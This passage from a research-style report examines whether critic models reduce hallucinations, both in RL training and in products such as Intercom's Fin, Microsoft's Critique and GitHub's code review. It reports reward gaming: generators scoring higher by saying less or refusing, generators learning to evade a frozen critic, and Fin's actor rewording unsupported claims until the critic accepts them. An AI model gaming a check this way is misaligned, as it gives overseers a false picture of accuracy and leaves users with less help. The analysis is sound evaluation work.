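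They also did not test the trained critic on biographies with known errors, a test that would have measured its sensitivity and false-alarm rate. The critic may have become better at recalling the facts needed to recognize an error. Or it may have learned which kinds of claims this generator tends to get wrong, such as the dates of minor awards, and flagged them without recalling the correct answer. Either improvement would help in training, but the second would be less useful for checking text from another generator.

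### Fact checks as the reward

A simpler approach rewards the generator according to a fact check of the whole text, without a critic that proposes errors. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested two such rewards, both developed by other researchers. One is the text's VeriScore, which applies the F1@K formula to claims checked by a web search. The other is a binary reward based on retrieved documents. The table gives the average VeriScore, as a percentage, on five sets of questions that call for long answers.

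| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 |

The two smaller Qwen models gained almost nothing, even when the reward and the test used the same measure. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model improved a little, and Llama improved substantially. Luo and colleagues ran these methods for comparison with their own, so more careful tuning might produce better results. The results also don't show that RLAC is better, because its generators were trained and tested on the same kind of biography and their FActScore didn't depend on how many facts they wrote.

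Luo and colleagues built a critic into the generator. They had a model reason about each question before answering, used web searches to check the claims in every step of its reasoning, and labeled each step as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the answers to remove or soften whatever came from unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised the share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%. They then trained the model to write the reasoning, the labels and the revised answer on its own, without searching.

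The finished model therefore acts as a closed-book critic of its own draft. Its average score was 73.05 for Qwen3-14B and 71.79 for Llama-3.1-8B, higher than with either reward. The two smaller Qwen models also improved, to 63.23 and 69.11, and further training with a stronger model as teacher raised their scores to 66.10 and 70.63. One plausible reason is that a label for each step is easier to learn from than a single reward for the whole answer. But the model also learned from GPT-5's revisions, which may explain part of the improvement.

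### Raising the score by saying less

A generator can avoid errors by learning which claims are false or by making fewer claims. If the reward is 1 when every claim is supported and 0 otherwise, the biography from the earlier example, with 20 claims that are each 95% likely to be true, earns about 0.36 on average. A biography with five such claims earns 0.77. Adding a claim that is true with probability q multiplies the expected reward by q, so even a claim that is 99% certain lowers it.

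Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a reward of this kind. A language model split each long answer into claims and compared them with reference documents. The researchers also subtracted up to 0.2 from the reward for answers with little information. In the example above, cutting the answer from 20 claims to five gains 0.41, so this penalty is too small to offset the gain.

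The next table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on LongFact and the FActScore biographies. The fact check covered only the final answer in one version and also covered a summary of the model's reasoning in the other. The last two columns come from multiplying the number of claims by the reported share that were correct.

| Test and version | Claims per answer | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
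| LongFact, before training | 22.6 | 20.3 | 2.3 |
| LongFact, answer checked | 11.2 | 10.8 | 0.4 |
| LongFact, answer and summary checked | 14.7 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| Biographies, before training | 16.6 | 4.8 | 11.8 |
| Biographies, answer checked | 5.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Biographies, answer and summary checked | 8.0 | 6.1 | 1.9 |

On LongFact, the model made about two fewer incorrect claims per answer, but also between six and ten fewer correct ones. The biographies had far more errors to remove, and the number of correct claims rose in the version with the summary. The share of biographies without a single error, which is the usual headline figure, rose from 5% to 44% in both versions, although one produced more than twice as many correct claims as the other. Refusals also counted as error-free, and the trained models declined to answer about 30% of these requests.

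Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to encourage fuller answers. In one, a language model compared each answer with the original model's and rewarded the more informative one. This hardly changed the number of claims, perhaps because the comparison model marked down the original answers for their many errors. The other rewarded the number of claims directly, which produced longer answers but the lowest accuracy of all the versions.

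Counting claims doesn't distinguish important facts from filler, so the same group later rewarded specific content. In *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), two language models wrote a list of points that a good answer to each question should cover, and a third merged the lists. The resulting "rubric" gives most of its credit for required points. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with different combinations of three terms:

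reward = 0.5 · G + 0.4 · C + 0.1 · P

G is 1 if the answer contains no unsupported or contradicted sentence and 0 otherwise. C is the share of the rubric that the answer covers, with some extra weighting. P is 1 if a language model ranks the answer above one from the untrained model.

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Rubric coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
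| G only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| C only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| All three terms | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

Rewarding only support made the answers shorter and less complete, while rewarding only coverage more than doubled their length and halved the share that were fully supported. Rewarding both improved support and coverage over the untrained model, but the gain in support was less than half of that from rewarding support alone. The two goals conflicted less for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Weighting them equally raised its share of fully supported answers from 20.6% to 49.9%, almost as high as rewarding support alone did, and also increased coverage.

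None of these rewards helped with biographies written from memory, where the share of error-free answers stayed near zero. Wang and colleagues attribute this to gaps in what the models had learned about the people. A reward of 0 or 1 from a fact check can train a model to leave out a birth year it hasn't learned, but the reward doesn't contain the right year.

RLAC required a fixed number of sentences, which made it harder for the generator to raise its score by writing less. With the frozen critic, the generator still raised its score by putting fewer facts into its eight sentences.

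### The hallucination tax

The opposite problem arises when training rewards only correct answers, because refusals are then never rewarded. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) uses the term "hallucination tax" for the resulting harm, in which a model trained this way becomes more likely to invent answers to unanswerable questions. The paper tests for this with synthetic mathematics problems that can't be answered. The theory of 0/1 grading predicts this behavior even with a perfectly accurate critic.

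Wang and colleagues used the same test in their 2025 experiments. Before they trained the models, Qwen3-4B recognized 5.5% of the unanswerable problems and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B recognized 40.6%. These figures show how often the models fail to decline, but measuring how much of that failure comes from training on correct answers would require testing the same model before and after such training.

The researchers then made a quarter of the mathematics problems in training unanswerable and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. The share of unanswerable problems that the models recognized rose to 74–78% for Qwen and 82–84% for MiMo. The incentive to decline is fairly weak, because guessing still earns a higher average reward than refusing whenever the chance of being right is above 10%. It was enough to make Qwen decline more SimpleQA questions, which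 it almost never answered correctly. In the version that also checked a summary of its reasoning, Qwen's wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, and its correct ones from 2.7% to 1.8%. On the easier TriviaQA, wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% and correct ones rose from 33.7% to 45.4%.

The models learned to decline much faster than they learned to answer. On TriviaQA, MiMo's wrong answers fell steeply in the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy rose mostly afterwards. The ability to decline was also fragile. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model recognized none of the unanswerable questions.

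### Critics that write feedback

In another group of experiments, the critic gives the generator advice instead of naming a claim for someone to check. Most of these experiments did not measure factual accuracy.

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, replaced the value network with a critic that predicts in words how a task will go. To train it, they let the actor take one step, had the model describe the likely future from there, and merged the step and the description into a training target. This is temporal-difference learning with text in place of numbers. The critic uses its predictions to assess the actor's step, the actor revises the step in response, and training teaches the actor to produce the revised step directly.

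The tests covered competition mathematics, the game Twenty Questions and simulated customer service. With the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ, the method completed 56% of the online-retail customer-service tasks, compared with 52% for PPO, but solved slightly fewer mathematics problems. To evaluate the critic, Hong and colleagues had another language model convert its written assessments into probabilities of success. On retail tasks, these probabilities had an explained variance of 0.33, up from 0.18 before training, while an ordinary numerical critic reached 0.41. Written assessments may be easier for an actor to use, but here they predicted success less well. These figures also don't measure whether the critic would notice a false statement.

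A critic can also adapt to the model it advises. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), the critic's reward came from a language model that judged whether the criticism identified a real weakness, whether the actor followed it, and whether the text improved in that respect. Training alternated between the critic and the actor for three rounds. The 8-billion-parameter actor's score on WritingBench, a test of writing quality, rose from 72.33 to 76.72. It reached only 75.41 with advice from a much larger but untrained critic.

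Kim and colleagues came closest to measuring factual accuracy when they tested research reports. They used a language model to count the key points from reference material that each report contradicted. The share of points contradicted fell from 1.15% to 1.03%, a change not much larger than the variation between repeated runs. Their reward is also a weak safeguard against factual errors, because the language model that assigns it may make the same errors as the critic and accept a mistaken correction.

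An earlier experiment did have people judge factual accuracy. In *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a frozen language model marked good and bad passages in a generator's summaries of Reddit posts, and the marked passages earned small additional rewards during PPO training. Five raters compared 200 summaries and found those from this method more factual than those from ordinary PPO. For a summary, "factual" most likely means consistent with the post. The critic, GPT-3.5, was also far more capable than the generator, GPT-2, so the result is weak evidence about critics that know no more than the model they are checking.

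## Reports from products that use a second model as critic

In the training experiments, criticism changed the generator's weights. In products that use a critic, the criticism usually changes only the text shown to the user. Companies have published much less about how well this works, and most of what they have published measures whether sources support the text rather than whether the text is true.

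### Intercom's loop

The software company Intercom sells Fin, an agent that answers customers' questions from a business's help pages. Parfenov (2025), in *An Actor-Critic Approach to Reduce Hallucinations*, describes how Intercom added a text critic to it:

1. The actor writes an answer from the help pages that a search has retrieved.
2. The critic gets the same pages, the conversation and the answer. It goes through the answer line by line, quotes each sentence that the pages don't support, gives a reason and rates the severity.
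3. If the critic objects, the actor writes a new answer. Its prompt now contains the failed answer, the quoted sentences and the critic's reasons, with an instruction not to repeat the mistakes.
4. This continues until the critic clears the answer. After three rounds without clearance, the question goes to a human representative.

Parfenov took the name "actor–critic" from reinforcement learning, but the loop has no reward, value estimate or training. The critic's objections affect only the answer in progress, so the actor can make the same mistake with the next customer. The critic is just a prompt, and Parfenov doesn't say in the post whether it runs on a different model from the actor.

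In one example, a customer asks how to reset a forgotten password. The actor's first answer says that a six-digit code will arrive by SMS. The critic quotes this sentence and points out that, according to the help pages, the code comes by email. It also flags a later sentence about what to do if the SMS doesn't arrive. The second answer correctly mentions an email. Catching the error required no prior knowledge of the company's software, because the right page was in the critic's prompt.

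Two other examples show that the critic rejects claims the sources don't support, whether or not they are true. A customer asked where to get financial advice and whether it would cost anything. The actor correctly replied that advice usually costs money and that fees vary, but the critic objected because the help pages don't mention fees. Another customer asked whether connecting two products cost extra. The actor said it didn't, the critic found nothing about this in the sources, and the revised answer left the claim out.

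In both cases the revised answer no longer addressed the customer's question about cost. Under its prompt, the critic accepts an answer that misses the question as long as the sources support every statement. This is a defensible rule for a business that could be held to whatever its agent promises. But it means an unsupported claim can count as removed when the customer has simply been told less, much as some of the trained generators raised their scores by making fewer claims.

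### What the 148 cases measure

Parfenov tested the loop on 148 known hallucinations. It removed the hallucination in 75% of cases (111) and passed the question to a person in 19% (28). In the remaining 6% (9), the actor reworded the unsupported claim instead of correcting it, and the critic accepted the new version. The generators in the training experiments learned to evade a fixed critic over many rounds, but here the actor did so after a single objection in its prompt. With so few cases, the true evasion rate could plausibly be from 3% to 11%.

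Intercom had collected some of the 148 cases from customer feedback and others by running the critic, so Parfenov tested the critic partly on errors it had already caught. If half the cases came from the critic and it failed on none of them, all nine failures would be among the 74 cases that customers reported, a rate of 12% instead of 6%. The test also couldn't include errors that neither a customer nor the critic had noticed. Customers will notice an SMS that never arrives, but they may not notice a wrong statement about fees until much later.

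The results look too clean for an unselected sample because the three outcomes add up to 100%, leaving no cases where the critic missed the original error. By comparison, ChatGPT missed roughly a quarter of the unsupported facts in its own biographies, even when given Wikipedia passages.

The test also lacks a comparison in which the actor writes a second answer without criticism. A language model's output is partly random, and Parfenov describes these errors as rare, so some would probably have disappeared on a second attempt anyway.

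The post gives no false-alarm rate, and one can't be measured on a set that contains only faulty answers. With errors this rare, a critic that objected to only 5% of the good answers could send back more good answers than faulty ones. Each unnecessary rewrite would take time, and some would lose correct information or send the customer to a human representative.

The critic cleared 81% of the cases after one round and another 7.3% after two, which leaves fewer than 12% that it never cleared. Yet 19% went to a person, so about 7% must have gone to a person even though the critic had cleared an answer. These may be the same cases that took two rounds, for example if the cleared answer said only that the information wasn't available. If so, the later rounds never produced an answer that helped a customer.

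### Microsoft's Critique

Microsoft's Critique is a feature of Researcher, an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches the web and a user's work files and writes long reports. According to Microsoft's help page, OpenAI's GPT drafts the report and Anthropic's Claude reviews it.

*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes a reviewer model that checks whether the sources are reputable, whether the report covers the request, and whether reliable sources support each key claim. The reviewer then writes an improved version itself instead of returning the draft to the first model. Microsoft's tests compare finished reports rather than individual objections, so they don't measure the reviewer's sensitivity or false-alarm rate.

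The main result comes from DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks from the search company Perplexity. Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points more than the best system in the benchmark's paper, *DRACO* (Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which was Perplexity's Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6. Deep Research had scored 50.4 out of 100 with the same judge, which puts Critique at 57.4. The standard error was 1.90 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

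This comparison doesn't isolate the reviewer's contribution, because the two products also differ in their search tools, prompts and drafting models. Such differences can change a score by 7 points. With the same judge, Perplexity's system gained 7.1 points when Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5. It also scored 7.7 points more than Opus 4.6 did with ordinary search and code tools.

Microsoft also ran a much more informative comparison, between Researcher with and without Critique. Critique raised the score for breadth and depth of analysis by 3.33, for presentation by 3.04 and for factual accuracy by 2.58. All the gains were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The overall improvement was significant in eight of the ten subject areas. The exceptions were academic questions and searches for a single obscure fact, where the results varied widely.

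Even this test doesn't show that a model from a second company is needed. The version without Critique had no second pass, so a GPT model reviewing its own draft might have produced part of the same gain.

The size of the gains is also unclear because the post doesn't state their scale. *Microsoft Refines Research Agent's Depth, Quality By Tapping Anthropic and OpenAI Models* (Smith, 2026) reports them as improvements of 32% in breadth and 46% in presentation. Those percentages would imply starting scores of about 10 and 7, far below the 36% or more that other systems scored in these categories in the DRACO paper, though with a different judge. Microsoft may have counted how much each category added to the total score. Accuracy would then have contributed the smallest of the three gains, even though it accounts for about half of DRACO's criteria.

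### How DRACO grades accuracy

The tasks in DRACO started as real requests to Perplexity from September and October 2025, chosen from those where users seemed unhappy with the answer. A language model removed personal information and made the requests more specific and demanding. Experts in fields such as medicine, law and finance then helped write a list of criteria for each task. The lists average 39.3 criteria, of which 20.5 concern factual accuracy.

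A language model judges whether a report meets each criterion. Criterion i has a weight wᵢ, which is positive for something the report should contain and negative for something it should avoid. The score is

(sum of wᵢ over the criteria that the report meets) / (sum of all positive wᵢ)

with results below 0 counted as 0. Of the 20.5 accuracy criteria per task, 20.1 are positive and only 0.4 are negative. Almost all of the accuracy score therefore depends on whether the report correctly states the facts that the experts expected.

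Suppose a task about Marie Curie gives 10 points each for her birth year, her birthplace, her first Nobel Prize and her second. A report that leaves out the birth year scores 30 out of 40, and so does one that wrongly gives it as 1876. A report that gets all four facts right but falsely adds that Curie taught at Oxford scores 40, unless one of the rare negative criteria covers that claim.

A reviewer can therefore raise the accuracy score by adding missing facts, without removing any false claims. gauravanand attributes the accuracy gain to the reviewer challenging weak claims. That may explain part of the gain, but Critique also looks for gaps in coverage, and its largest improvement was in breadth. To separate the two effects, Microsoft would have to count the false claims in the reports before and after review.

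The scores also depend heavily on the judge. Perplexity's best system got 70.5 from Gemini 3 Pro, 75.5 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4 from GPT-5.2, the judge that Microsoft used. *DRACO* describes the ranking of the systems as stable across judges. The top two places are stable, but one pair lower down changes order. OpenAI's research system based on o3 beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.4 points with Gemini as judge and lost by 9.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Microsoft's tests, both the drafting model and the judge came from OpenAI, which creates a risk of favoritism or shared errors. The expert criteria limit this risk because the judge mostly compares a report with a list, but Microsoft could have checked for it by repeating the test with another company's model as judge.

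Critique is still not generally available, according to the latest entries on Microsoft's public roadmap. When Microsoft launched it on March 30, 2026, the company planned to run it by default whenever users left the choice of model on "Auto". Under Microsoft's *MC1265765* (2026), a notice to administrators updated in April, it runs only when a user selects it. In August the company postponed general release from July to December 2026, according to Microsoft's *RM558538* (2026). Until then, only members of its early-access program can use Critique, and their administrators must first allow Claude models. The notices don't explain either change.

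### Several reviewers for one code change

GitHub's results for code review come closer to isolating the effect of a second model. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes a test on 219 proposed changes to open-source projects. With a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, while the best setup with one model caught 61.3%. Both had the same budget, so the difference isn't due to the pair doing more work. But GitHub also used this benchmark to develop its product, so the result could be better than it would be on new code.

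GitHub now sells three levels of review. In the cheapest, several reviewers work independently, and the system publishes a comment if enough of them report the same issue. The other two add a model that checks the findings. In one case, a reviewer warned that an app could crash if a product was missing, but another file showed that the app already handled this. The checking model had access to that file, so it had grounds to drop the warning.

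| Level | Reviewers | Estimated share of issues caught | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4, with a vote | 57% | about 4 minutes | $0.19 |
| Balanced | 3, plus a checker | 61% | about 4 minutes | $1.18 |
| Max | 8, plus a checker | 67% | 12 minutes | $7.90 |

Balanced costs about six times as much as Lite and catches 4 percentage points more of the issues. Max costs almost seven times as much as Balanced and catches another 6 points. GitHub tested Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million proposed changes and Max on 30,000 internal reviews, so the levels may not have been tested on equally difficult code.

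Balanced had the highest precision of the three, with 75% of its comments pointing to real issues. The precision calculated earlier for critics checking texts in which one claim in 20 is wrong was only 13% to 27%. Bugs are probably more common than that in proposed code, and a review contains only about one comment, so the system can keep just its strongest objections.

When a critic combines several models by voting, it removes many false alarms but also discards reports of real errors that only one model notices. A company would add a different model to catch those errors. A checker with access to more evidence can keep such a report if the evidence supports it.

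The code results are only a rough guide to how well a critic catches factual errors, because the two are checked differently. A reviewer can often confirm a bug by reading other files in the same project, but needs an outside source to confirm that a birth year in a report is wrong.

### Checking one AI with another at work

Some business leaders in the UK manually use one AI to fact-check another, according to *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026), an article about a survey by the research company GWI. Of the leaders surveyed, 56% said they had made a major decision based on AI output that later turned out to be wrong or misleading.

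The article describes 26% of respondents as "more than half" and gives neither the number of people surveyed nor the wording of the questions. The practice could mean anything from asking another chatbot "Is this right?" to having a second model search for evidence. A chatbot without sources may make the same mistake as the first model, and yes-or-no check questions worked less well than open ones in the experiments by Dhuliawala and colleagues.

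A survey of 2,000 UK workers suggests that most employees don't check AI answers. TechRadar's *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* reports that 24% verify an answer before acting on it, and that 39% have acted on answers that turned out to be inaccurate or unsuitable. The learning company O'Reilly commissioned the survey and has an interest in showing that workers need training.

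Neither survey measured whether checking with a second AI works. The share who reported a bad decision (56%) doesn't show this either, because the article doesn't compare leaders who cross-check with those who don't. Such a comparison could also be misleading, since people who check more will discover more of their mistakes.

### What happens in ordinary use

Despite these gaps, company reports contain information that laboratory tests rarely provide. Parfenov found that most of Fin's escalations happened because the help pages didn't contain the answer. This problem never arises in a benchmark that supplies a relevant document with every claim. For Intercom, writing the missing help page may help more than improving the critic.

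A product can also pass difficult cases to a person, an option most laboratory tests leave out, so human review adds to the time a critic requires. Help Net Security reports that at the security company Forescout, an automated analysis of networking software took about 10 hours and produced 312 possible vulnerabilities. Researchers then spent about 80 hours testing and reviewing them, and confirmed 99. Their work took roughly 15 minutes per candidate, or 48 minutes per confirmed flaw, so the critic's running time was a small part of the total.

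The acceptable delay depends on the product as well. A programmer can do other work during a 12-minute review, but a customer in a chat window won't wait that long for a password reset. Parfenov calls the delay in Fin reasonable but gives no figure, and Microsoft's post doesn't include the time or cost that Critique adds to a report.

Nobody seems to have published an independent test of Fin's loop or of Critique. Trade coverage such as Smith's repeats Microsoft's own results. Companies also choose which results to release, and they have little reason to report that a critic made their product worse.

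The most important missing figure is how many errors remain in the answers that the critic passed. To measure this, a company would need people to fact-check a random sample of those answers, including ones that nobody complained about. This takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If 1 in 200 answers is wrong, a sample of 1,000 will contain about five errors, but it could easily contain two or eight by chance. To show reliably that a critic had cut the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, people would have to check about 4,700 answers produced with the critic and another 4,700 produced without it. A set of 148 known errors takes far less work to assemble, but it can't be used to measure how often customers still get a wrong answer.
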